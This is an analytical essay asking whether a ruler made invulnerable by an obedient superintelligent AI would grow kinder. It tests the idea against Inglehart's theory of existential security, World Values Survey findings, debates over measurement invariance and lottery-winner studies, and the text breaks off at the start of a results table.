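# Existential security and value change: would a ruler with nothing to fear become benevolent?

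## The claim that a fully secure ruler would become kinder

Existential security is the sense that one can take physical and economic survival for granted. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart made it central to his theory of how values change. He argued that people who grow up without hunger, war or destitution come to care less about order and income and more about freedom, and more readily accept people unlike themselves. Much of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), a series of representative national surveys conducted in waves since 1981 in over 100 countries.

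Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a similar effect in a single person. Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that secure power "probably purifies" whoever holds it. He defended the same view that year in a debate with a writer who signs as cousin_it. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human.

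Suppose that a fifty-year-old politician gains control of such an AI, which obeys only her. Nobody can kill or overthrow her. She needs no one's labour or taxes, because the AI can produce whatever she asks for. She is a post-scarcity ruler, meaning a person with lasting control over others who faces no threat to their life or rule and no shortage of material resources. Would she treat her subjects better over time, and if so, why? No such person has ever existed, so any answer has to draw on evidence about people who only partly resemble her.

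### Scarcity and socialization

Inglehart's theory, set out in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), combines two hypotheses. One, the scarcity hypothesis, holds that people most value what they need and lack. A man lost in a desert thinks of little but water. Once he has water he looks for food, then for savings, and later he may want expensive goods mainly to impress acquaintances who have less. Inglehart believed that many younger middle-class Europeans had moved beyond this last stage, to aims with no direct connection to economic security. He drew on the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who ranked human needs in a similar order. In *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (2007), Inglehart likened the hypothesis to diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before.

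A footnote in the 1971 article reports that a conscientious objector in a starvation experiment gradually lost his interest in social welfare work after some weeks on a very meagre diet. Hunger can therefore crowd out an adult's concern for others, but it does not follow that a well-fed person grows more caring with each further increase in wealth.

Some things remain scarce even for a ruler who has everything that money can buy. Inglehart's examples of what people turn to under prosperity are belonging, esteem, and aesthetic and intellectual satisfaction, but not other people's welfare. A ruler who wanted esteem could try to earn it by governing well, or she could commission statues and make praise compulsory. The scarcity hypothesis gives some reason to expect that she would lose interest in money, but very little reason to expect any particular interest to replace it.

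The socialization hypothesis holds that people's basic values reflect the conditions they grew up in, so a society's values change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. Inglehart gives the example of a miser who grew up poor, saw hard work and thrift as the way out, and kept frantically accumulating wealth long after he had enough.

The main evidence for this hypothesis comes from comparing birth cohorts. In 1970 interviewers in Britain, West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands asked people to pick two of four goals for their country: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in important political decisions, and protecting free speech. Inglehart called those who chose order and prices materialists, and later called those who chose free speech and more say postmaterialists. Among people aged 65 and over, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists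 by more than 12 to 1, while among the youngest adults there were more postmaterialists.

A gap of this kind could mean that people become more materialist as they age. To test this, Inglehart and Christian Welzel (2005), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, followed the same cohorts over time. Inglehart reports that from 1970 to 2000 the cohorts moved towards materialism when inflation rose and moved back afterwards, and that none was more materialist at the end than at the start.

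The socialization hypothesis predicts little change in the politician of fifty. Like the miser, she formed her values before her circumstances greatly improved. A society's outlook shifts because younger people replace its older members as they die. No one replaces the ruler while she stays in power, and if her AI prolonged her life, she could put that off indefinitely. An heir who grew up in the palace without fear or want would fit Inglehart's theory much better.

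Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, dispute the importance of early experience. They found that economic security in youth had no significant effect on postmaterialist values later in life. In their analysis, the state of the economy mattered only at the time of the interview, and education explained why younger cohorts scored higher. If adults respond to present conditions, a ruler who becomes secure late in life could still change her answers. But if education explains the difference between young and old, there is less reason to think security is the cause.

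Inglehart described adults whose values changed late in life. In *Cultural Evolution* (2018), he attributed the initial growth in acceptance of gay people in rich countries to generational replacement. Once the new norm seemed dominant, pressure to conform began to favour it, and change sped up. By 2015, he wrote, even elderly judges on the US Supreme Court "wanted to be on the right side of history". Such pressure comes from people whose opinions are hard to ignore, so it would not affect a post-scarcity ruler, who can ignore anyone.

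Herd's argument requires adults to be far more changeable than the socialization hypothesis allows. He assumes that they are, and he gives his ruler decades or centuries to change. The cohort studies cover thirty years, so they cannot settle what would happen over several hundred. But given their findings, Herd bears the burden of proof for the first few decades, which the ruler's present subjects would live through.

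### Three routes from security to kindness

A secure ruler might behave better for quite different reasons, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The ruler's values might change, and she might come to care more about other people for their own sake. Inglehart's theory bears directly only on this route. The best evidence would come from studies that measured people's values before and after they became more secure, preferably in adults, and preferably including what they were willing to give up for others. The change should largely persist even if danger later returned.

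Alternatively, she might lose a motive for cruelty. Rulers imprison and kill people they fear, and a ruler with nobody to fear has no such reason, even if her character has not changed. The relevant evidence is how governments behave under varying degrees of threat. If this is right, repression should fall as threats recede and rise when they return. But rulers have also harmed people for profit, out of conviction, for pleasure, or because they did not care what a project would do to those in its way.

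A commenter on Herd's essay objected that good people refrain from harming others even when tempted, so removing the temptation does not make anyone good. This is correct about character, but it matters less to the ruler's subjects, who are better off if the arrests stop for any reason. Their safety would then depend on the ruler continuing to feel safe.

Generosity might also become so cheap that even a slight concern for others was enough. A little arithmetic makes the reasoning clear. Let b be the benefit of a gift to the subjects, c its cost to the ruler, and w the weight that she places on their benefit compared with her own. She gives when

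w × b > c.

If w is one thousandth, she will make a gift that lowers her own satisfaction by one unit only if it raises her subjects' satisfaction by more than a thousand units. Now suppose that she has reached satiation, the point at which more of a good adds almost nothing to a person's satisfaction, and that the same gift lowers hers by only a ten-thousandth of a unit. She will now make the gift if it raises theirs by more than a tenth of a unit, even though her values, w, have not changed.

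The calculation works for any w above zero, however small. It fails if the ruler is indifferent to others (w = 0), and if she enjoys their suffering (w < 0), abundance also makes it easier for her to be cruel. How much she sacrifices also depends on what she gives. She could house every subject without noticing the expense, but letting them vote her out of office would mean giving up control, which no quantity of goods makes less scarce. The giving of very rich people would be useful evidence, as would the spending of rulers with large revenues that they did not have to extract from their subjects, especially if it showed whether they gave away anything they would have missed.

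In a calm and prosperous reign, a ruler whose values had changed could look the same from outside as one who had merely lost a motive for cruelty, or one who gave only because it took little sacrifice. Under any of them, the prisons could be empty and the shops full. But the first credible plot would restore the motive for cruelty, and a shortage of resources would end the easy giving. Only a change of values would give the ruler's subjects some protection in either event.

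### Tolerance and benevolence

"Kinder" can also mean either more tolerant or more benevolent. Tolerance means accepting that others live as they choose, which may require no sacrifice. Benevolence means giving up resources or control for the good of others, including those who cannot retaliate or reciprocate. A landowner who does not object to how his tenants pray, marry or vote is tolerant, but he is not benevolent if he would rather let them go hungry after a bad harvest than forgo the rent.

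The surveys that link security to better attitudes measure tolerance far more directly than benevolence. In one item, respondents say whether they would reject foreigners, homosexuals or people with AIDS as neighbours. This item belongs to a broad dimension of tolerance, trust and autonomy that Inglehart and Welzel call self-expression values, which they contrast with survival values. Welzel later refined this dimension into an index of emancipative values.

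Inglehart associates *survival* values with the view that government should ensure that everyone is provided for. More secure societies, at the self-expression end, lean the other way. This shows that a society can become more tolerant without demanding more strongly that everyone be looked after. It does not prove that secure people are unkind, since those who live close to poverty have more reason to ask for public provision, and people can favour private giving over state welfare.

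Other researchers measure tolerance and benevolence separately, or nearly so. *Human Values and Modernization* (2019) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's values survey, which has two main axes. One runs from conservation to openness to change. The other runs from self-enhancement (pursuing one's own success and dominance) to self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others). These axes match tolerance and benevolence only roughly, but a ruler could become much more open to change and remain as self-seeking as before.

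### The steps from a survey to a ruler

The surveys are relevant to whether the ruler's values would change. Predicting her conduct from them requires five steps, each of which could fail even if the others held.

The argument requires security to cause the change in values, not just correlate with it. In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel (2010) report strong correlations between self-expression values and economic development, which they take to suggest causal links. They do not try to demonstrate those links there, but they cite earlier tests that support some of them. Besides security, they also name the influence of work in a knowledge economy, which requires individual judgement where older jobs required routine. The ruler would gain security without doing this kind of work.

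The claim also applies evidence about populations to an individual. Inglehart and Welzel themselves point out that a relationship found across countries need not hold among the people within them. In Inglehart's example, religious people are happier than less religious people within most countries, yet the people of modernized, secular countries are happier than those of poorer, highly religious ones. The same may be true of security. On Inglehart's account, a person's sense of security depends partly on welfare institutions and on how secure the surrounding society feels, so most of the survey evidence concerns security that most people in a society share. The ruler has private security, beyond what most others have, and it could have different effects.

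Another problem is that the mechanism may not extend from ordinary people to rulers. Inglehart describes an "Authoritarian Reflex" in which people unite behind a strong leader and against outsiders when survival is uncertain. Obeying the leader means putting their own goals second, which they are less willing to do once they feel safe. This explains why secure people want freedom from their rulers, but it gives a ruler, who obeys nobody, no corresponding reason to want freedom for her subjects. Inglehart and Welzel add that publics with self-expression values act to keep their governing elites responsive. Leaders in secure countries may therefore behave well partly because of pressure from voters and protesters, who would have no power over a post-scarcity ruler.

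A ruler whom security had made more tolerant would not necessarily be benevolent. Tolerance might lead her to leave her subjects alone, but if she owned the land, the machines and the food supply, they would need her help to survive.

Finally, the claim requires people to act on the values they state. Inglehart knew that nearly everyone favours free speech when asked about it alone, so the 1970 interviewers made people choose between goals. But the choice was still hypothetical. A respondent who ranked free speech above order did not have to listen to anyone in particular, whereas the ruler would have to hear her own subjects call her a tyrant and let them continue.

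## What the World Values Survey found about security and tolerance

### Scoring one respondent

Much of the research on security and tolerance uses Welzel's index of emancipative values. Welzel defines these values as a preference for a life free from external domination, for other people as well as for oneself. The *Online Appendix* to his book *Freedom Rising* (2013) gives the wording of the twelve questions and the rules for scoring them. The questions form four components of three each. Welzel scores each answer from 0 to 1, averages the three answers in each component, and then averages the four components to get the index.

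Suppose an interviewer questions the tolerant landowner who would let his tenants go hungry rather than give up the rent, and he answers as follows.

| Component | What the questions cover | His answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal autonomy | Whether independence, imagination and obedience are especially important for children to learn | Names independence only | (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67 |
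| Gender equality | Whether men have more right to scarce jobs, whether university matters more for boys, whether men make better political leaders | Undecided on jobs, strongly disagrees with the rest | (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.83 |
| Sexual freedom | How far homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable, from 1 to 10 | 8, 6 and 10 | (0.78 + 0.56 + 1) / 3 = 0.78 |
| People's voice | Whether free speech, more say in government, and more say at work and in the community are top aims for the country | Free speech first, say at work second | (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.50 |

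He earns a full point for leaving obedience off his list. To convert the ten-point answers, Welzel subtracts 1 and divides by 9.

The landowner's overall score of 0.69 is high. *Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015) reports cross-country averages of 0.31 for sexual freedom, 0.36 for voice, 0.44 for autonomy and 0.56 for gender equality, or about 0.42 overall. But none of the twelve questions is about what he would give up for anyone, so his score would be the same if he let his tenants off the rent after every bad harvest.

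An absolute ruler's subjects would care most about her answers on voice, the component about letting other people decide things. Her views on sexual freedom would be a poor guide to those answers. Among individuals, Alexander and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.23 between the two components, so either accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Someone can accept divorce and homosexuality and still see no need for people to have more say in government. The correlation between country averages is much stronger, at 0.59.

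### The utility ladder of freedoms

Welzel explains the spread of these values with his utility ladder of freedoms. He observes that a guaranteed freedom is of little use to people who lack the means to act on it. A free press does little for a farmer who cannot read, as does the right to choose an occupation for a girl who will work in her parents' field from the age of ten. As incomes, schooling and life expectancy rise, people have more choices to make, and they lose more when somebody else makes them.

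He then assumes that people come to value whatever has become useful to them. He argues that evolution gave humans the ability to recognize opportunities, because those who missed them did badly. As a population's means grow, its members should therefore come to support universal freedoms and climb the ladder more or less together.

Welzel's emphasis differs slightly from that of Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis. Inglehart expected people to turn to freedom once they no longer had to worry about survival, whereas Welzel expects them to turn to it because they can now use it.

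On the ladder, a guarantee, meaning a law or custom that stops others from interfering with people, becomes more useful as their means grow. A post-scarcity ruler has more means than anyone, but she doesn't need such a guarantee because nobody can interfere with her. Like Inglehart's Authoritarian Reflex, the ladder explains why her subjects would want freedom but gives her little reason to grant it.

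### Countries, decades and generations

Alexander and colleagues tested the theory on the sexual-freedom component alone. Welzel had not done this, which they considered a serious gap because attitudes toward sexual freedom were changing unusually fast and met strong religious resistance. They measured acceptance using questions about homosexuality, abortion and divorce, the only ones on the subject that every round of the survey included. Country averages ranged from 0.03 in Bangladesh and 0.05 in Zimbabwe to 0.69 in Norway and 0.80 in Sweden.

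To explain these differences, they built an index of "life opportunities" from life expectancy, low fertility, schooling, average income and equality of income. Long lives and decent incomes are close to what Inglehart means by existential security, but the index combines them with schooling and small families, which are not. Duch and Taylor's objection that education, not security, explains the change in values therefore applies here too. The wider data do little to separate these explanations, since favourable conditions tend to occur together. All 28 of the conditions that Alexander and colleagues examined, including peace, the rule of law and the absence of state repression, went with greater acceptance of sexual freedom.

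Every measure ran from 0 to 1. Across 81 societies, a country at the top of the life-opportunities scale scored 0.21 higher on acceptance than one at the bottom, with civic rights, international exchange and the values of culturally similar countries held equal. The model accounted for 72 per cent of the differences between countries. When a measure of secularity replaced international exchange, the figure for opportunities fell to 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

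Alexander and colleagues conclude that longer and easier lives make people less religious, which in turn makes them more willing to accept abortion, divorce and homosexuality. The timing supports this conclusion. Good conditions in a generation's youth predict how secular it is later, and a secular environment in its youth predicts how accepting it is later, but the researchers found no effects in the opposite direction. A ruler who had no religion when she came to power would therefore have little room to become more tolerant in this way. A lack of religion also does not guarantee tolerance, since China and Vietnam are both very secular but score low on acceptance.

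The evidence on change over time covers fifty societies, with an average of seventeen years between the earliest and latest surveys. Acceptance rose by more than 0.05 in 37 of them and fell by more than 0.05 in five. It rose more where life opportunities improved more. An improvement across the whole scale of opportunities went with a gain of 0.28 in acceptance, after allowing for where each country began. In Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, where opportunities improved least, people became more religious. An expansion of civic rights had no measurable effect. If this is right, better living conditions changed people's minds, rather than the experience of democracy. Anyone who expects a ruler with nothing to fear to become benevolent needs a result of this kind.

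The other components of the index rose too, at least in rich countries. In eleven postindustrial societies surveyed in both the first and fifth waves, a span of 27 years, acceptance of sexual freedom rose by 0.20, support for personal autonomy by 0.18, for people's voice by 0.12 and for gender equality by 0.10. The whole index rose by 0.15. Support for people's voice, the component that would matter most to a ruler's subjects, rose less than support for sexual freedom or autonomy.

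Elsewhere the whole index has hardly moved. Freedom House, an American organization, grades countries on political rights and civil liberties. Among the countries it rated "Partly Free" or "Not Free" in 1995 that have at least fifteen years of survey data since 1990, the average score rose from 0.35 to 0.36.

Alexander and colleagues also compared generations. They divided the people of 85 societies into 510 groups, six birth cohorts per society, and looked up the conditions in each country while each group was growing up. Life opportunities alone accounted for 32 per cent of the differences in acceptance between groups, and civic rights alone for 7 per cent. The two jointly accounted for another 29 per cent, which no statistical method could divide between them. This is good support for the socialization hypothesis, but for these earlier decades the researchers had to represent opportunities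 by literacy and urbanization, neither of which directly measures how secure people felt.

A second result from the same cohorts is more favorable to Herd, who needs adults to be able to change. In the eleven societies with the longest records, every generation became more accepting as it aged, although the gaps between generations stayed about as wide as before. Even people who were already forty or fifty in 1981 changed their minds. But the views of their children and colleagues, and those in their newspapers, were changing at the same time, so the data cannot show whether they would have changed alone.

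The survey interviews different people in each round, so it cannot track how one person's values change. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that a causal reading of their results is partly speculative. Studies of recessions and lottery wins come closer to an experiment.

### Shared and private security

All of these results concern shared conditions. Alexander and colleagues predicted that private advantages would have less effect on people's values.

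Their reason is that support for universal freedoms is reciprocal. People more readily grant freedom to others when others grant it to them. This exchange needs many people who have a use for freedom. If only one family in a village has schooling, money and spare time, that family may value its own liberty highly, but its neighbours have little to gain from the exchange and little reason to uphold it.

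Alexander and colleagues tested the prediction by applying multilevel regression to the answers of 132,099 people in 89 societies. This method estimates the influence of people's own characteristics alongside that of their society. The researchers measured each person's education and secularity as the difference from the national average, so the coefficients for these characteristics describe what is associated with being more educated or more secular than one's compatriots.

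Secularity gives the fairest comparison, because the same questions measure it in the person and in the society. The coefficient was 0.18 for a person's own secularity and 0.46 for the society's. If a woman became less religious by half the length of the scale while everyone around her stayed the same, the model implies that her acceptance of sexual freedom would be 0.09 higher. If the whole country, including her, shifted by the same amount, her acceptance would be 0.23 higher, with the additional 0.14 due to the change in the people around her.

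The comparison for opportunities is much rougher, because the measure of a society's life opportunities combines health, income, equality, schooling and family size, while the personal measure covers only schooling. The first had a coefficient of 0.34 and the second had one of 0.09. A broader measure of personal advantage that included income and physical safety might have had a larger coefficient. The study is therefore weaker evidence about private security than its general conclusion suggests. It shows that a person's own schooling and irreligion have weaker effects than shared conditions, but not whether the same is true of personal wealth or safety.

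Education also went with a larger increase in acceptance where the population was more secular and had more civic rights. The effect of even a private advantage therefore seems to depend partly on what other people have.

None of the coefficients for personal advantages is negative, so these results don't suggest that being better off than one's neighbours makes a person intolerant. But the effect of education is small, at 0.09 between an unfinished primary education and a university degree. If private security worked in a similar way, the politician who became a post-scarcity ruler might be only slightly more tolerant than before. She would also be far outside the range of the data. The people in the sample had a little more or less than their compatriots, and nobody knows whether the relationship would hold for someone with absolute power.

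The reciprocity argument is a bigger problem for the optimist than the size of the coefficients. Ordinary people respect the freedom of others partly because they want others to respect theirs. The ruler's subjects cannot threaten her freedom, so she gains nothing from such an arrangement. The process that Alexander and colleagues say spreads these values through a society would not reach her.

If the ruler made everyone else secure as well, her subjects would probably become more tolerant, and she might too if she lived among them and cared about their opinion. This may be the most hopeful way to read the survey evidence. But it assumes she has already chosen to share what she has with people who can do nothing for her, when the question is whether she would.

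### Rich countries that grew apart

Even shared prosperity does not always lead to the same values. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the survey answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. They calculated each country's average answer to forty questions that appeared in every wave of the survey, then measured how widely those averages were spread. The spread should have shrunk if all countries were converging on the same values.

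The spread of opinion between countries grew for 27 of the 40 questions, and most for those closely related to emancipative values. Between the first wave and the last, it increased by 141 per cent on homosexuality, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. On average, people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive on such questions, while opinion in Asia and Africa changed little.

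Australia and Pakistan show how far apart two countries could move. Between their first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Pakistan is much poorer, so this case alone does not contradict Inglehart or Welzel.

Hong Kong and Canada are a better test, because both had an income per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the justifiability of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. People in Hong Kong became more tolerant as they grew richer, but the gap between the two places widened by half. Hong Kong had also passed from British to Chinese sovereignty in 1997, and Jackson and Medvedev note that this may have affected people's values.

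Jackson and Medvedev's results for larger groups of countries follow a similar pattern. In Europe, the richer a country was, the more its values differed from the world's typical answers. They found no significant relationship in Asia or in Africa, but advise caution because these comparisons used fewer countries. Japan, a rich country outside the West, had values fairly close to those of Germany and the Netherlands in the seventh wave. The oil-rich Gulf states are harder to explain with the theory.

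Across the 52 countries in the seventh-wave comparison, similar income was the best predictor of similar values, with a standardized coefficient of 0.59, against 0.35 for geographical closeness and 0.15 for similar religion. The coefficient for geographical closeness had risen from 0.16 in the first wave. Most of the divergence in values took place between the first and fifth waves. The spread then levelled off on the questions where it had grown most, so the data do not show rich and poor countries moving ever further apart.

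These findings qualify the earlier ones. Alexander and colleagues, whose data ended in 2008, found that acceptance started lower in East Asian societies but that nothing about the region slowed its rise. In more recent surveys covering more countries, acceptance appears to have risen more slowly outside the West, and in some places not at all.

Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth and power may have encouraged non-Western countries to affirm their own traditions, much as it encouraged Western ones to affirm individual freedom, but they call for more research on cause and effect. If something similar happened in individuals, security would strengthen the values a ruler already held. A ruler brought up to prize personal freedom might become more liberal, while one brought up to prize obedience might insist on it with fewer compromises, since she would no longer need anyone's goodwill.

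### Whether countries' scores can be compared

Comparisons of this kind assume that people in different countries understand the questions and use the answer scales in the same way. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, gives the example of two countries whose people hold equally favourable views on an issue and rate their agreement on a four-point scale. People in one country like to choose the strongest answer, while people in the other prefer moderate ones. The first country averages close to 4 and the second close to 3, so a researcher reports a large difference in values where there is none. Clumsy translations can have the same effect.

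Statisticians look for such problems by testing for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The weakest form, configural invariance, requires only that the same questions belong together in every group. Metric invariance also requires a step up the scale to have the same size in every group, and scalar invariance further requires the scale to start from the same point. It is safe to say that one country's average is higher than another's only if scalar invariance holds at least approximately.

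Sokolov applied these tests to the ten cultural zones into which Welzel divides the world. The full index failed even the least demanding test. In every zone, at least one of the twelve questions was barely related, unrelated or negatively related to the others in its component. Sokolov had to drop the question on free speech in five zones before his model would run. He concluded that researchers should not use the index to compare countries.

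The sexual-freedom component did much better. It failed the strict versions of the metric and scalar tests but passed an approximate version, which allows for small differences between groups. In the supplement to his article, Sokolov compared the raw country averages for this component with averages corrected for the remaining differences. The two correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 in three of the four waves he compared. In the other, the correlation was 0.82, and Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia fitted worst. In several Muslim-majority countries, attitudes to homosexuality were only weakly related to attitudes to abortion and divorce. Sokolov connects this with Islamic law, which treats homosexual acts as crimes but allows abortion and divorce in some circumstances.

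Welzel has defended his index several times. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, objected to judging an index by whether its parts correlate with each other when the index as a whole is strongly linked to the things theory predicts. He and Inglehart pointed out that their measures account for 60 to 80 per cent of the differences between countries in many indicators of development and good government, and argued that an index that measured nothing could not do this.

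Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) offer a later defence in *Non-invariance?*, which first appeared online in 2021. They attribute most test failures to the arithmetic of survey scales, which have a highest and a lowest answer. If nearly everyone in a country chooses the lowest answer to two questions, the answers barely vary and so cannot correlate strongly. The test would then indicate that the questions do not belong together in that country, even though everyone understood them.

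Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that statisticians have methods designed for answers of this kind, and that Welzel's reasons for exempting his index from the usual standards were insufficient. Their most important objection was that the appeal to outside evidence already assumes that scores are comparable between countries, because showing that a country's score goes with its level of development requires comparing those scores. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, maintained that the standard tests are inconclusive when countries' averages differ greatly, and again pointed to how well the index predicts other things.

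Sokolov's results give the critics some support on the arithmetic. He had already used a method suited to answers in a few ordered categories, and the index still failed. The sexual-freedom questions did best of the four components, even though they have the lowest average and many people in most countries choose the bottom of the scale. If the limits of the scale fully explained the failure, these questions would be expected to do worst.

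The critics' objection is weaker when security is measured by life expectancy or income. These figures come from official statistics, so a national habit of choosing extreme answers cannot distort them. Unless such habits themselves follow economic development, they would normally weaken the measured link between security and tolerance rather than create it. The risk of distortion is greater when both measures come from the questionnaire. When Sokolov simulated two attitudes with a correlation of about 0.25 among individuals and added a modest national bias to both, the correlation between country averages rose to 0.55.

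This is a problem for the best evidence on shared and private conditions. The coefficient of 0.46 for a society's secularity compares one set of survey averages with another, so national bias could have inflated it. The coefficient of 0.18 for a person's own secularity is probably too low, because careless and accidental answers weaken correlations between individuals but largely cancel out in a national average. Measurement error may therefore explain some of the gap between the two coefficients.

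Probably not all of it is. When Sokolov corrected the sexual-freedom scores in one real case, their correlation with people's willingness to fight for their country shrank only from −0.50 to −0.44. That correction covered only one of the two measures and concerned a different question, but an error of this size would leave most of the difference between 0.46 and 0.18 in place.

If Sokolov is right about the full index, it cannot support rankings of countries by overall score, or claims about how closely that score follows wealth or security across the world. The link between good living conditions and acceptance of sexual freedom would remain, because that component is roughly comparable between countries. So would most findings about change within a single country, where the language and habits of answering stay much the same from one survey to the next. Sokolov cites a study of the shorter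 postmaterialism questionnaire in ten countries over some twenty years. The measure stayed consistent over time everywhere except Denmark, but it was not consistent between countries. The divergence Jackson and Medvedev report also rests on change within countries, and a fixed national habit of answering could not by itself make Australians and Pakistanis move in opposite directions.

If Welzel is right, the index is sound but describes nations, not individuals. The Quality of Government Institute's *Emancipative Values Index* entry defines it as measuring "a national culture's emphasis on universal freedoms". Welzel and Inglehart wrote that they did not design such measures to capture consistent personality traits, and that the patterns they have in mind sometimes exist only in groups. Sokolov objects that individuals' values must matter to their theory of democratization, because it works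 through what individuals want and do. But on Welzel and Inglehart's account, a secure person may not combine tolerance in private life with support for giving people a voice, even though a secure nation does.

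## Recessions, threats and lottery wins as tests of the theory

Secure countries tend to be more tolerant, but security may not be what made them so. Tolerance may make a country richer by letting unusual people work and trade in peace, and good schools may produce both wealth and tolerance. Events that make people more or less secure for reasons unrelated to their values offer a better test. Recessions and threats affect whole populations, while lotteries change the fortunes of individuals at random. Most of the people in studies of these events were adults, so their answers also help to show whether becoming secure at fifty could still change a politician's values.

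### Whether answers follow the economy

Duch and Taylor found that postmaterialist answers depended on the state of the economy at the time of the interview, not on security in youth. Clarke and Dutt (1991), in *Measuring Value Change in Western Industrialized Societies*, had similarly analysed surveys of Western European countries from 1976 to 1986 and found that scores were very sensitive to short-term economic changes. They also objected that none of the four goals respondents could choose from concerned unemployment.

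The omission matters because respondents have to choose two goals from the list. Suppose a steelworker expects to lose his job while prices are steady. He has little reason to choose fighting inflation, so he picks order and, because nothing on the list is closer to his worry, more say in political decisions. That moves him from the materialist group to the mixed one, so the survey records him as less materialist in the year he became less secure. A recession with low inflation could therefore look like a rise in postmaterialism.

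Inglehart (2016) argued in *After Postmaterialism* that his theory had always allowed for effects of current conditions, which largely cancel out over decades. In 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by four to one in the six countries first surveyed that year. By 2006, postmaterialists were slightly ahead. There were several booms and slumps in between, so the business cycle is a poor explanation for a shift of that size.

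Inglehart also reported that value change slowed after the post-war boom ended. Young people in the 1980s grew up amid stagnation and high unemployment, and their early lives differed less from those of the generation before. The slowdown is better evidence for his theory than the long rise itself, because schooling continued to expand in those years. If education alone explained the difference between generations, there would be less reason to expect a slowdown.

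Both sides may be partly right, if childhood sets how a person usually answers and the economy shifts those answers temporarily. A ruler's answers might then improve soon after she became safe but worsen again in a crisis.

### When security declines

If security makes people tolerant, losing it should make them less so. Inglehart and others have used this reasoning to explain the recent success of populist parties in rich democracies. They argue that declining security has revived the Authoritarian Reflex and reversed some of the post-war change in values.

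The sociologist Robert Brym thought that Russia contradicted the theory, because its economy had grown for years without the expected change in values. Inglehart replied that this growth was mostly recovery from a collapse. Russian income per person, in constant dollars, fell from $5,883 in 1989 to $3,282 in 1998, and by 2015 it was only 10 per cent above its 1989 level. Over the same period crime rose and men's life expectancy fell. China had grown much faster, but many of its people could remember a famine that killed at least 30 million, so Inglehart expected few postmaterialists there either. Across countries, postmaterialism correlated at about 0.65 with income per person in 1995, but negatively with recent growth.

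This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test over short periods, since a country that grows rich without changing its values may need more time.

Postmaterialist values had become somewhat less common in the United States even though the economy was growing. Inglehart agreed with Brym that almost all the gains had gone to the richest one per cent, that median incomes had stagnated, and that the country's position abroad had become less secure. The decline fits the theory, because most people's security had not grown with total wealth. But this explanation covers a single country and was made after the event, and other things were changing at the same time.

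Election results are even weaker evidence. A party that starts to campaign against immigration can win over people who have always disliked immigration. Its vote would rise without anyone becoming less tolerant, so support for populists does not by itself show that insecurity changed people's values.

In his reply to Brym, Inglehart also says that income is only an indicator, and that the crucial factor is a person's *sense* of security. A post-scarcity ruler is safe by definition, but she may not feel safe. If she had survived three assassination attempts, she might keep suspecting her cooks for years after her AI had made poisoning impossible. Inglehart's theory gives no reason to expect her values to change until she believes she is safe.

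### Threats, attitudes and values

Dunn, Griffiths and Lamb (2017), in *The Human Empowerment Sequence and the Development of Libertarian Values*, suggest why people's answers might change in a crisis even if their values do not. They define values as general priorities that guide a person in many situations and stay fairly stable in adulthood, and attitudes as judgements about particular things, which can change quickly.

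On this definition, much of Welzel's index measures attitudes. Dunn and colleagues do consider the three questions about what children should learn to be about values. The six on gender equality and sexual freedom cover opinions on specific issues, such as divorce or women's right to a job when jobs are scarce. The three on people having a say fall in between, because they are about national goals for the next ten years. A fall in the index during a crisis may therefore reflect a change in people's opinions but not in their deeper priorities.

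Dunn and colleagues prefer to measure the underlying priority directly. They define authoritarians as people who rank social conformity above personal autonomy, and libertarians as people who do the reverse. A libertarian in this sense might support detention without trial after a bombing and oppose it again once she felt safe, without any change in her priorities.

Dunn and colleagues tested part of this account on the fifth wave of the World Values Survey. Libertarian priorities depended on the resources that people and their societies had while those people were growing up. Answers to Welzel's questions also depended on present resources, and libertarian people scored higher on them. The results, which Dunn and colleagues call initial evidence, support the distinction between early and current conditions. But they come from a single round of interviews that did not track people through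 a crisis, so they do not directly show how a threat affects people.

If Dunn and colleagues are right, a ruler's opinions could soften soon after the threats to her ended. She might lose interest in censorship, for instance, because she no longer associated criticism with danger. But a ruler who had always prized conformity would still prize it. They accept, however, that a long change in resources may shift an adult's values somewhat, so Herd's argument could still be partly right.

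### Lottery winners in Sweden

Lotteries avoid several of these difficulties. Among people with the same chance of winning a prize, luck alone decides who gets it, so winners and losers should not differ systematically in upbringing or education. A prize also makes one person richer without changing the neighbours' wealth, so it is the closest this research comes to testing the effect of security that only one person has.

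*Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of lottery winners' opinions. In 2016, five to 22 years after the draws, Sweden's national statistics office sent lottery players a questionnaire that did not mention lotteries. The 3,362 people who replied, 69 per cent of those contacted, had won a total of $277 million. For one lottery, the researchers compared each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets. For the others, they compared people who had won prizes of different sizes under the same rules.

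The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The average supporters of Sweden's left-wing and right-wing parties are about one standard deviation apart in their views on capital taxes. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Opinion | Change per $100,000 won | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
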